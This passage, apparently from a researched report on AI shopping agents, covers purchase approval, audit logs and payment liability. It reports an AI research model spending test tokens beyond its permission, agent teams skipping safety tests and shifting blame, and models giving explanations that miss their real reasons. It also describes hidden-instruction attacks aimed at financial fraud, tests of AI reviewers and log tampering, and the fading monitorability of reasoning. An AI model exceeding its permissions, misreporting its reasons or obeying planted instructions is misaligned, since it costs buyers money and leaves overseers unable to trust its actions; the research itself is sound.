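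Shops can also block an agent, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon argues that agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and copies account data. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

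The security worries are reasonable. Comet had a published flaw, and a shop that can't tell whether an order came from an agent or the customer will struggle to investigate a dispute. But these worries are a better argument for conditions, such as signed requests and separate logins for agents, than for a ban. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is more about what Amazon gains from a visit than about safety.

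For the buyer, an agent is a helper, which a shop does not normally get to choose. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August ruling that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, backed Perplexity's appeal. So did the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argued that a broad reading of the hacking law would also threaten journalists and researchers, who depend on tools that work through accounts users have chosen to share.

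Perplexity says Amazon's real aim is to suppress competition. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes the company as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Amazon has its own shopping agent and told the court in January that comparing it with Perplexity's was a distraction. The two may well differ technically, but a platform that sells goods and advertising and offers its own agent gains when customers cannot use anyone else's, so its judgement about which agents are too dangerous to admit deserves some suspicion. Perplexity also has a commercial interest, and its refusal to let Comet identify itself weakens its claim to be a mere helper, because a person sent to do someone's shopping would normally say so if asked.

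This disagreement also makes identification harder to adopt. An agent provider has little reason to sign its requests if the signature mainly helps shops block its agent, and shops have good reason to distrust agents that don't identify themselves. Visa's protocol helps only with shops that have already decided to accept agents. If such a shop admits only registered agents, the card networks decide which agents can buy there, and a customer who runs an open-source agent at home would still be refused.

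## When should a person approve a purchase, and does approval work?

Even when a shop accepts purchases by agents, the buyer may still have to approve each one. Both big consumer launches of autumn 2026 depend on this approval. It protects buyers only if they notice when something is wrong, and in recent experiments people allowed many actions they should have stopped.

### Five roles for the person

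Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work:

| The person's role | What the AI does | Example in shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | ChatGPT explains what noise cancelling does |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Buyer and chatbot narrow down a list of headphones |
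| Consultant | Leads, and asks the person for guidance | An agent plans a purchase and asks about budget and fit |
| Approver | Prepares the action for the person to authorise | ChatGPT Wallet and Muse |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | An agent buys data in stablecoins within a preset budget |

The roles describe stages of a purchase better than they describe whole products. Someone using ChatGPT Wallet may be a collaborator while the agent looks for headphones and an approver when it is time to pay.

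Robinhood, a US investment platform, lets customers connect their own agents, which can trade and spend on a credit card according to the customer's instructions. A customer who does not check each payment is an observer on the scale. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million payments initiated by agents in one week of February 2026. Mills does not report how many of them a person approved, so their place on the scale is unclear.

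The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

Approval also makes agents a little more acceptable to consumers. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills review, 30% said they would probably or definitely use an AI that managed their finances and asked permission each time, while 20% said the same of one that acted alone on preset goals.

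### What UK and EU law requires of the payer

In November 2026 Meta announced the UK launch of the agent Muse, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*. UK law regulates how people approve electronic payments, while US law has no general equivalent.

The UK and EU require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer has to prove their identity with two of three independent factors: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The payer must also be aware of the amount and the payee. For an online payment, the authentication produces a code that works only for that amount and payee, so a code for paying £110 to one shop can't be used to charge £130 or to pay another shop.

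This works well when the buyer approves a particular order, because the amount and the shop are known. An agent that pays later, while the buyer is asleep, cannot supply the buyer's fingerprint. Lawyers who have looked at the problem suggest several ways around it.

The buyer could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and let it make later payments with a stored token. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, suggests tokens that expire and cover only a limited range of purchases. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points to an existing exemption for trusted payees, which lets a customer put a shop on a list with their bank and make later payments to it without authenticating again. Small payments may also qualify for an exemption. Under current EU rules, a bank can skip authentication for online payments of up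 to €30 until the payments since the last check total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which count the bank uses.

Each route suits some purchases better than others. A list of trusted shops could work for an agent that reorders groceries, but it does not limit what the agent may buy there. It is also little help when an agent searches the whole web for the cheapest headphones, because the buyer cannot list in advance the shops the agent will find.

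That open-ended search is the most legally uncertain case because neither the final amount nor the payee is known when the buyer authenticates. A mandate with a price ceiling and a few named shops comes closer to what the law requires, but it is unclear whether a ceiling can stand in for a specific amount. Freshfields notes that none of the current rules explicitly consider authentication for payments that a person did not initiate. According to Solicitors Journal, stored consent will have to satisfy the requirements in substance as well as form. The UK government plans to move these requirements from legislation into FCA rules, which could settle some of these questions.

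Banks may require approval even where the law does not. Mills expects that a firm will ask the customer to confirm each step if it cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent. The customer would then approve purchases partly to protect the bank.

### When it is worth asking

A request for approval uses up some of the buyer's attention every time, but it saves money only when it stops a bad purchase. A reasonable rule is to ask when

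p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the purchase is bad, *d* is the chance that the person notices, *L* is the loss that could not be recovered, and *c* is the cost of the person's attention. The left side is the loss that asking prevents on average.

Suppose that 2% of purchases are bad and the buyer notices 60% of the bad ones. Checking an order takes 45 seconds, which costs $0.25 if the buyer's time is worth $20 an hour. The smallest loss worth asking about is then

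0.25 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60) ≈ $21

If the buyer starts approving purchases out of habit and *d* falls to 10%, the threshold rises to $125. These inputs are illustrative, and *p* is a guess because the companies that run shopping agents have not published how often those agents buy the wrong thing.

*L* can be much smaller than the price. If the $141 headphones can be returned for $15 in postage, asking saves 18 cents on average, which is less than asking costs. If the agent pays in stablecoins and the seller gives no refunds, *L* is the full $141 and asking saves $1.69 on average. So the same purchase can need approval with one payment method but not with another.

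The rule uses averages, so someone who could not afford to lose $300 should require approval at lower amounts than it suggests. It also treats *d* as fixed, but *d* probably depends on the threshold. A lower threshold means more requests, and a buyer who gets tired of them will check each one less carefully. Someone who chose $21 because they expected to catch 60% of bad purchases might, after a few months, catch so few that the right threshold is closer to $125.

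### How often people catch a bad request

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and that Android users paid limited attention to the permissions their apps requested. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it properly. In one eye-tracking study the paper cites, programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

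The largest test involving agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

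Buyers may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Someone spending their own $141 may look more carefully. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated reviewer. The decline over a session is harder to discount, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

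In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the person had asked and seven went beyond it. Two of those seven were purchases, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

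People who had to approve every action refused these two purchases 66% of the time. This suggests that 60% is a plausible value for *d* when requests are few and new to the person. The true value may be higher, since some people who approved the insurance may have noticed it and wanted it. But the session lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it shows little about how people would handle their hundredth request.

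The same group also mistakenly refused about 6% of the actions that their own tasks required. If redoing a wrongly refused purchase takes $2 worth of the buyer's time, these refusals add about 12 cents to the average cost of asking and raise the $21 threshold to about $30.

Setting rules in advance worked worse than reviewing every action. Yan asked a second group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. They then approved the insurance and the lounge pass 61% of the time each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who reviewed every action. Yan recruited some of its members later and could only place them in this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. All the groups reported feeling in control, which suggests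 that the feeling is a poor guide to how well approval protects someone.

The content of the request seems to matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably ask for a change rather than catch a danger. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a single step, so a shopping agent might do well to show the buyer its shortlist before it presents a total and asks for a fingerprint scan. Salerno and colleagues cite a 48-person experiment in which participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points in a task instead of only at the end.

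Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give agents. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. The same problem applies to an idea raised by Visa's Jack Forestell, that an agent might offer to stop asking after a thousand approvals. The agent may have chosen well each time, or the buyer may have stopped looking. The rate of returns and complaints would be better evidence for relaxing the checks.

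### Letting a second AI approve

Anthropic's AI reviewer checks each action that Claude Code is about to take and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems that aren't the user's. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people, and its performance did not decline over a session. Of the 116 commands it let through, the human testers caught six. Having a person check the commands the reviewer let through would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

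The reviewer is weaker against someone who tries to get past it. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of coding sessions, the reviewer missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that agents read, with goals that included financial fraud. These attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time without a reviewer and 6% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer. They almost never succeeded against the latest Claude models, even without a reviewer, so a reviewer adds most when the agent itself is easy to manipulate.

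It is unclear how much of this would carry over to purchases. A command that deletes a company's database is obviously dangerous, but an order for the wrong headphones looks much like an order for the right ones. A reviewer can easily check the amount and the shop against the buyer's request. To judge whether the headphones are good for running, it would need its own information about them, which the supervising agent in Project Vend lacked.

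When several agents work together, each can also rely on the others to do the check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software.

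Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system. When they did see that it would harm patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as someone else's responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work.

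A similar gap could open if one agent searched for headphones, another compared them and a third paid. Each could do its part correctly without anyone checking the final order against the original request. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no payments and only Claude models, but their results suggest giving one agent the job of checking, along with the power to stop the payment. That agent might also refuse some good purchases. In the sepsis task, catching more patients always meant spending more, so the experiment shows that a safety lead made teams more cautious, but not that it improved their judgment.

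### Every purchase, large ones, unusual ones, or a delay

Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases in a month, none of them refundable: thirty at $10, eight at $60 and two at $300. As before, 2% are bad and each approval request costs the buyer $0.25.

| The buyer approves | Requests | Cost of attention | Loss prevented if *d* = 60% | Loss prevented if *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | 40 | $10.00 | $16.56 | $2.76 |
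| Purchases above $21 | 10 | $2.50 | $12.96 | $2.16 |
| Purchases above $125 | 2 | $0.50 | $7.20 | $1.20 |

Approving everything prevents the most loss, but reviewing the thirty small purchases costs $7.50 in attention and saves at most $3.60. An attentive buyer does best with the $21 threshold, which leaves them $10.46 better off than no approval. For a buyer who catches only one bad purchase in ten, the $125 threshold is the only one of the three worth having, and it gains them $0.70. An attentive buyer is also more likely to become inattentive with forty requests a month than with two.

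Requiring approval only above a set amount has the same weakness as limiting each payment, because an agent can split a large order or repeat a small one. The agent's software could instead require approval whenever total spending since the last approval passes the threshold. The EU's exemption for small payments already includes a running total like this.

Some purchases are much more likely to be bad than others, so a person can be asked to approve only the unusual ones. For a first order from an unknown shop, *p* might be 10%, and the threshold drops to about $4. For the usual printer cartridges from the usual supplier, *p* might be 0.2%, and the threshold rises to about $208. But software has to recognise what is unusual, and a fraudster will try to make a purchase look ordinary. Existing fraud checks can also mislead. Freshfields points out that many treat a burst of payments as a sign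 of a stolen account, although an agent may make one legitimately.

A third group in Yan's experiment provides a rough test of this. An AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the person for approval, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. Fewer and better-chosen approval requests did not make people more careful, at least in such a short session. Every group saw the same plain description of each action. Adding "you did not ask for this" might work better, and Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend separating what an agent may do from what the user intended.

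The agent can also announce a purchase, wait a day and go ahead unless the buyer cancels. This saves time because the buyer can look through several purchases at once. If looking through ten takes 45 seconds, *c* falls to 2.5 cents per purchase, and even a buyer who notices only 30% of the bad ones should check anything above about $4. The danger is that a purchase goes ahead if the buyer doesn't respond, so *d* has to include the chance that the buyer never opens the message. A day's wait can also mean losing a cheap fare or the last pair in stock. With stablecoins, the wait must come before the wallet signs.

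According to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), UK payment firms can already hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into sending it and they need time to contact the customer. A firm could perhaps use this power when an agent seems to have led the buyer into a scam, but not when a purchase is merely a poor choice. There seems to be no good test yet of how many unwanted purchases a cancellation period would stop.

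### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

The usual objection to requiring approval is that people delegate shopping to save time, and an agent that keeps asking for permission gives the work back to them. Solicitors Journal makes this point about confirming every action, and the law firm Pinsent Masons considers strong customer authentication poorly suited to agents that make many payments.

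The objection is weak for the headphones. Finding a good pair might take the buyer half an hour, worth $10 at the same $20 an hour, while approving the agent's choice takes 45 seconds, so the buyer keeps nearly all the saving. The objection is stronger when the agent has to stop and wait. If it finds a cheap flight at 2 a.m. and the fare expires before the buyer wakes up, asking for approval loses the fare and also takes the buyer's attention.

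People also find ways around frequent requests, which can leave them less protected than a modest number of requests would have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue" and notes that users could avoid the requests by turning off permission checks. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks bypassed. Similarly, a shopper tired of approving $10 purchases may let the agent make all purchases without approval, including $300 ones.

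Asking a person to approve each very small payment makes no sense. The median stablecoin payment in You and colleagues' sample was about half a cent, so an approval that took 25 cents' worth of the buyer's attention would cost fifty times as much as the payment. For payments this small, a buyer can sensibly approve only the total budget.

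## What should the records contain, and what can they prove?

When a buyer approves only a total budget, nobody looks at the individual payments until something seems wrong. The buyer, the shop and the bank then have to reconstruct the purchase from records, and a single company holds most of those records.

### Seven records of one purchase

An audit trail is a record of what the buyer permitted and what the agent decided and paid, which a third party can check afterwards. For the headphones, it needs seven parts:

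| Record | What it should contain | Who normally holds it | Does the issuer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The buyer's exact words, with the time | Agent provider | No |
| Mandate, if there is one | The signed terms and who signed them | Agent, merchant, credential provider, network, processor (each holds part) | Only if someone shares the payment part |
| Options seen | Pages, prices, rankings and advertisements | Agent provider, if it keeps them | No |
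| Agent's actions | Searches, changes to the basket, failed attempts | Agent provider | No |
| Approval | What the screen displayed, when, and how the buyer agreed | Agent provider or wallet company | Only if it checked the buyer's identity itself |
| Payment | Amount, merchant, time, token | Everyone in the payment chain | Yes |
| Delivery | What arrived, where and when | Merchant and carrier | Only if the merchant submits it in a dispute |

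Mandates barely change the issuer's position. Card disputes start with the issuer, but AP2 does not list it among the parties that may supply either mandate in a dispute. The specification also does not specify how long the parties must keep their documents or how anyone else can obtain them, though it notes that an automatic way to request a checkout mandate would be very useful.

The record of which options the agent saw is the easiest part to lose, because no payment depends on it. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which handles payment disputes, advises merchants and banks to document permission when the buyer delegates and to log the agent's behaviour throughout the purchase. The company sells a system that does this, but the advice is sensible, because a log that starts at the checkout cannot show why a good $90 pair never reached the shortlist.

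### A chain of fingerprints

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes edits visible because each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one.

Suppose the buyer set a limit of $130 including tax and delivery, and the agent spent $141 anyway. The agent provider logs three figures. As a toy fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the new figure and keeps the last three digits:

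| Entry | Figure | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buyer's limit | 130 | 17 × 0 + 130 = 130 | 130 |
| 2. Price of the pair | 129 | 17 × 130 + 129 = 2,339 | 339 |
| 3. Total charged | 141 | 17 × 339 + 141 = 5,904 | 904 |

If the provider later changes the limit to 150 to hide the mistake, the first fingerprint becomes 150, but entry 2 still contains the old one, 130. The provider can recalculate the other two fingerprints as 679 and 684, making the log consistent again. But the log now ends in 684, so anyone who kept a copy of 904 can tell it has changed. The buyer could receive the original number, 904, with the receipt.

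The toy version is easy to fool, since a limit of $1,130 would give the same fingerprint as $130. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, also numbers each entry, so its checking software can tell a missing entry from an altered one. It lets the operator store the latest fingerprint in an outside system. Without that, a rewrite of the whole log would go undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator keeps the only copy, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

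### Why a second record matters

A hash chain protects log entries only after they are written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the software that runs the agent write false logs. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

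Logs can also be unintentionally incomplete. Another widely used coding agent, run as released, omitted some of the model's attempted actions from its log in 19 of 28 runs.

Reading a log carefully is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues gave logs to three AI examiners, and the best one identified the fault the agent had been working on in 91% of runs. But when they altered one detail of a log, the same examiner noticed only 49% of the time, and a panel of people noticed 37% of the time. Comparing the log with a second one, kept outside the agent's software, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The agents were coding in a sandbox where all their traffic could be monitored, so a shopping agent would probably be harder to record this thoroughly.

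Several companies already record payments independently, so a buyer can check an agent's log against their records. If the log for March lists three purchases and the card statement shows four, the buyer knows that something is missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives three explanations for this kind of mismatch in a constructed example with emails: the agent acted outside its logged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account. Giving the agent its own card would rule out the third.

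Zhao and colleagues recommend fixing four things before anyone examines the records: the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. For example, "The agent buys only what I approve" is too vague to check, but "Every charge to this card in March had an earlier approval naming the shop and the total" can be checked against the card statement and the wallet's approvals. Confirming this claim requires matching every charge to an approval, while a single charge without one disproves it, provided the list of approvals is complete. If the wallet company has lost a day's approvals, the verdict for that day should be "undecidable". The researchers have not yet tested the method.

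Comparing different companies' records works for the amount, the shop and the approval. But usually only the agent provider has a record of the search that led to the headphones, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Two designs from 2026

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The agent connects to the checkpoint as if it were the tool, and the real tools accept connections only from the checkpoint. The checkpoint allows each request, sends it to a person for confirmation, or rejects it, according to a signed mandate and without using an AI model.

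The checkpoint then logs the request, the exact version of the mandate, whether each condition was met, and the decision, including refusals. For a $141 order, a reader of the log could see that the amount and the shop passed and that the mandate required a person's confirmation. A hash chain links the entries, and an outside service regularly timestamps the latest ones. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could still suppress entries made since the last timestamp.

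*Mandato* is still under construction, and the paper gives an evaluation plan instead of results. Under its demanding targets, every request that reaches a tool must have a log entry even when parts of the system crash, and 95% of automatic checks should add no more than 5% to a typical tool's running time. Racioppi also plans to measure how often people abandon a confirmation.

ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment systems, has proposed a protocol that concentrates on the payment itself. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, illustrate it with an invented firm whose finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When a $3,800 invoice arrives from an established supplier, the payment goes through these steps:

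1. The agent drafts the payment, and software computes a fingerprint of its details, including the payee, account, amount and currency.
2. A rules engine checks the supplier, the limits and whether the director's delegation is still in force.
3. The system sets aside $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
4. It issues a permission that works once, for that fingerprint only.
5. The payment software recomputes the fingerprint from the instruction it is about to send, uses up the permission and sends the payment.
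6. The system records each stage through to settlement and seals the records together.

If the bank later returns the payment, the system adds a linked record and leaves the original unchanged.

Setting the money aside in step 3 also prevents the overspending that can happen when running totals lag behind payments. If two $4,000 payments arrive together when $5,000 of the allowance remains, only one can go through.

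Five of the company's executives wrote the scenario as an illustration, so it is not evidence that the protocol works in practice. Even if the protocol works, the records would show only that the director had authorised this kind of payment and that the money went to the destination in the approved instruction. The records would look the same if the supplier had billed for computing it never provided. Blackburn and colleagues list deception about an invoice's legitimacy among the remaining risks.

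### Three uses for the same log

Settling a dispute takes the fewest records because the questions are narrow. Did the buyer permit this shop and this amount, and did the goods arrive? With AP2, a checker recomputes the fingerprint of the shop's signed order, confirms that both mandates refer to it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. These checks don't show that the headphones arrived, so the shop also needs the carrier's record. Who wins then depends on the rules that apply.

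Finding the cause of an error takes much more than payment records. If the agent bought two pairs instead of one, the payment records would show two orders, but not whether the agent misread the request or lost track of the first order. Researchers can separate such causes in tests, where they know what the agent should have bought. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), replaying one agent's steps showed that it found 85% of the wanted items, the most of any agent tested, but that about 11% of the items in its final baskets were unwanted. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown that the agent was good at finding items but didn't stop adding them when it should have.

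Outside a test, the request has to supply the standard for judging what the agent did. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent must move every basket item rated below 4.2 to a wish list, including a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. An investigator can compare the umbrella's rating and the final basket with the agent's claim to have finished. A request for something "good for running" gives an investigator no such number to check.

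Some problems can't be seen in any single log, even a complete one. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had AI models choose between two similar products, one with an added sentence such as a best-seller claim, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, so the six looked equally strong. But the price increase that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest wording, a $100 pair of headphones could cost $121 and still be chosen half the time.

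A buyer who paid $121 would find nothing odd in the log, because the purchase was within budget and the agent chose a reasonable product. The effect appears only when someone compares many purchases, or runs the same choice repeatedly with and without the sentence. In *CAVEAT*, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 in 60 attempts to 48 in 60. Agent providers are best placed to look for such patterns, because they hold many buyers' logs.

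Somebody also has to read the logs. OpenAI's logs showed its research model spending a stranger's test tokens, but the company took three months to notice.

### Is an agent's explanation evidence?

Buyers will ask an agent why it chose one pair over another, and it will usually give a fluent answer. Researchers have tested in several ways how far that answer reflects the real reason.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked AI models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, described by four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They used each AI model's earlier choices to build a statistical model of what drove its decisions. The statistical model correctly predicted 80% of new choices, so the decisions were far from random. But the attribute the AI model named matched the one the statistical model ranked highest only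 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The AI models tested were fairly small, and the statistical model only estimates the real cause of their decisions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. If an agent says it chose a product for its low weight, it should be less likely to choose a heavier one. Across 18 models, reading the explanation removed 11% to 37% of observers' mistakes. The model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. However, 5% to 15% of explanations misled every observer.

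Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can justify a choice the model has already made, or leave out the computation that mattered. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that no leading developer reports a full set of tests for such failures. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as a record. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

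An agent's explanation is therefore useful for guiding an investigation, but it is weak proof of why the agent made a choice. Its factual parts are easy to check. If the agent says it chose the cheapest water-resistant pair, the saved pages will show whether a cheaper one was available. It is harder to establish whether water resistance was the real reason. The best test is to change one thing and run the choice again. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. With prices and ratings equal, adding a short sales message shifted the choices of most models by 10 to 60 percentage points. If removing a "best seller" label changes which headphones the agent buys, an explanation that mentions only battery life is incomplete.

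An agent's logged reasoning deserves more weight when it reveals a breach than when the agent uses it to deny one. The log of OpenAI's research model is convincing because it shows the model considering whether it had permission to spend the tokens. If the log had contained no such passage, that would have been weak evidence that the model stayed within its permissions.

### Privacy, storage and secrecy

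A full log can reveal a lot about a buyer. For example, a request for headphones might mention a husband's birthday and his recent ear surgery, which neither the shop nor the bank needs to know about.

The usual approach is to keep the whole record but show each party only the fields it needs. AP2 aims to protect the buyer's conversation, purchases and payment details this way. In a dispute over the $141 charge, the issuer could receive the price ceiling, the permitted shop, the receipts and proof of delivery without seeing the conversation. Racioppi's log can replace sensitive values with fingerprints, so the holder can later reveal a value and prove it is the original.

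The fingerprint of a short value can reveal that value. An amount under $150 has only about 15,000 possible values in cents, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each one and find the match. Mixing in a random number prevents this, which is why AP2 requires shops to sign orders in a way that includes randomness.

The contents of a record can also be deleted without breaking a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and decisions, so the chain still passes its check.

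Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. If an agent reads 30 pages of 100 kilobytes each, a purchase takes up 3 megabytes. A million purchases take up 3 terabytes, which costs roughly $70 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Screenshots would take up much more space. Protecting the data is probably the larger expense, because a database of a million shopping conversations would attract thieves.

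Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Davies and Bearman accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A neutral examiner could be given similar access in a large dispute, but this would hardly be practical for every $141 purchase.

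Showing only selected fields works better for settling disputes than for finding patterns, which requires many buyers' requests and the pages their agents read. An agent provider can search its own logs without disclosing them, but it may not want to publish what it finds. It can also withhold the field that would show its agent was at fault, or it may not have kept that field. An auditor who followed the method of Zhao and colleagues would name the missing record and call the question undecidable, but someone would still have to bear the $141 loss.

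## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Somebody has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong, even if the records never explain it. Suppose the buyer asked for wireless headphones under $150 and let the agent pay without further approval. The purchase could fail in four ways:

- The agent pays $189 for a pair.
- The agent pays $141 for a wired pair.
- The agent pays $141 to a fake shop, and nothing arrives.
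- A thief steals the agent's payment credentials and buys a $900 laptop.

The $189 charge went through because the buyer gave the limit only to the agent and set none on the card.

The issuer's duty to refund depends mostly on whether the buyer authorised the payment, and a buyer can authorise a payment for a bad product. These rules predate AI agents, and courts have barely begun to apply them to purchases by agents.

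### Debit cards in the United States

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

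A buyer who gives an agent a debit card is in much the same position, and so bears the whole $189. The buyer probably can't avoid this by arguing that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, the buyer made the payment, and if the agent provider made it, the buyer had given the provider access.

The buyer is also responsible for the wired pair. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list the errors a bank must correct, such as unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes. The list does not include unsuitable goods or goods that never arrive. US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases, so the buyer has to rely on the shop's return policy or the card network's chargeback rules.

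For the same reason, Regulation E probably does not cover the $141 paid to the fake shop, because the agent had authority to make that payment. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how an agent might mistake a phishing page for a real shop and paste in the buyer's card number. If the fraudster then used the number for further charges, those should count as unauthorised, because the CFPB says a consumer who is tricked into revealing account details has not "furnished" them. The CFPB's examples all involve tricked humans. The same reasoning ought to apply to a tricked agent, but nobody seems to have tested it.

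The buyer is well protected against the thief. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a buyer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that the cap is $500. A buyer who learns of the theft on Monday and calls the bank on Friday could lose $500 if the thief bought the laptop on Thursday and the bank shows that a call within two business days would have prevented the purchase. A buyer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that.

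Under CFPB guidance, carelessness does not raise these caps and no contract can waive them. The caps also apply when a hacker steals payment details from a company the consumer shared them with, presumably including an agent provider. Buyers often pay less than the caps because the card networks have their own "zero liability" rules.

### Credit cards in the United States

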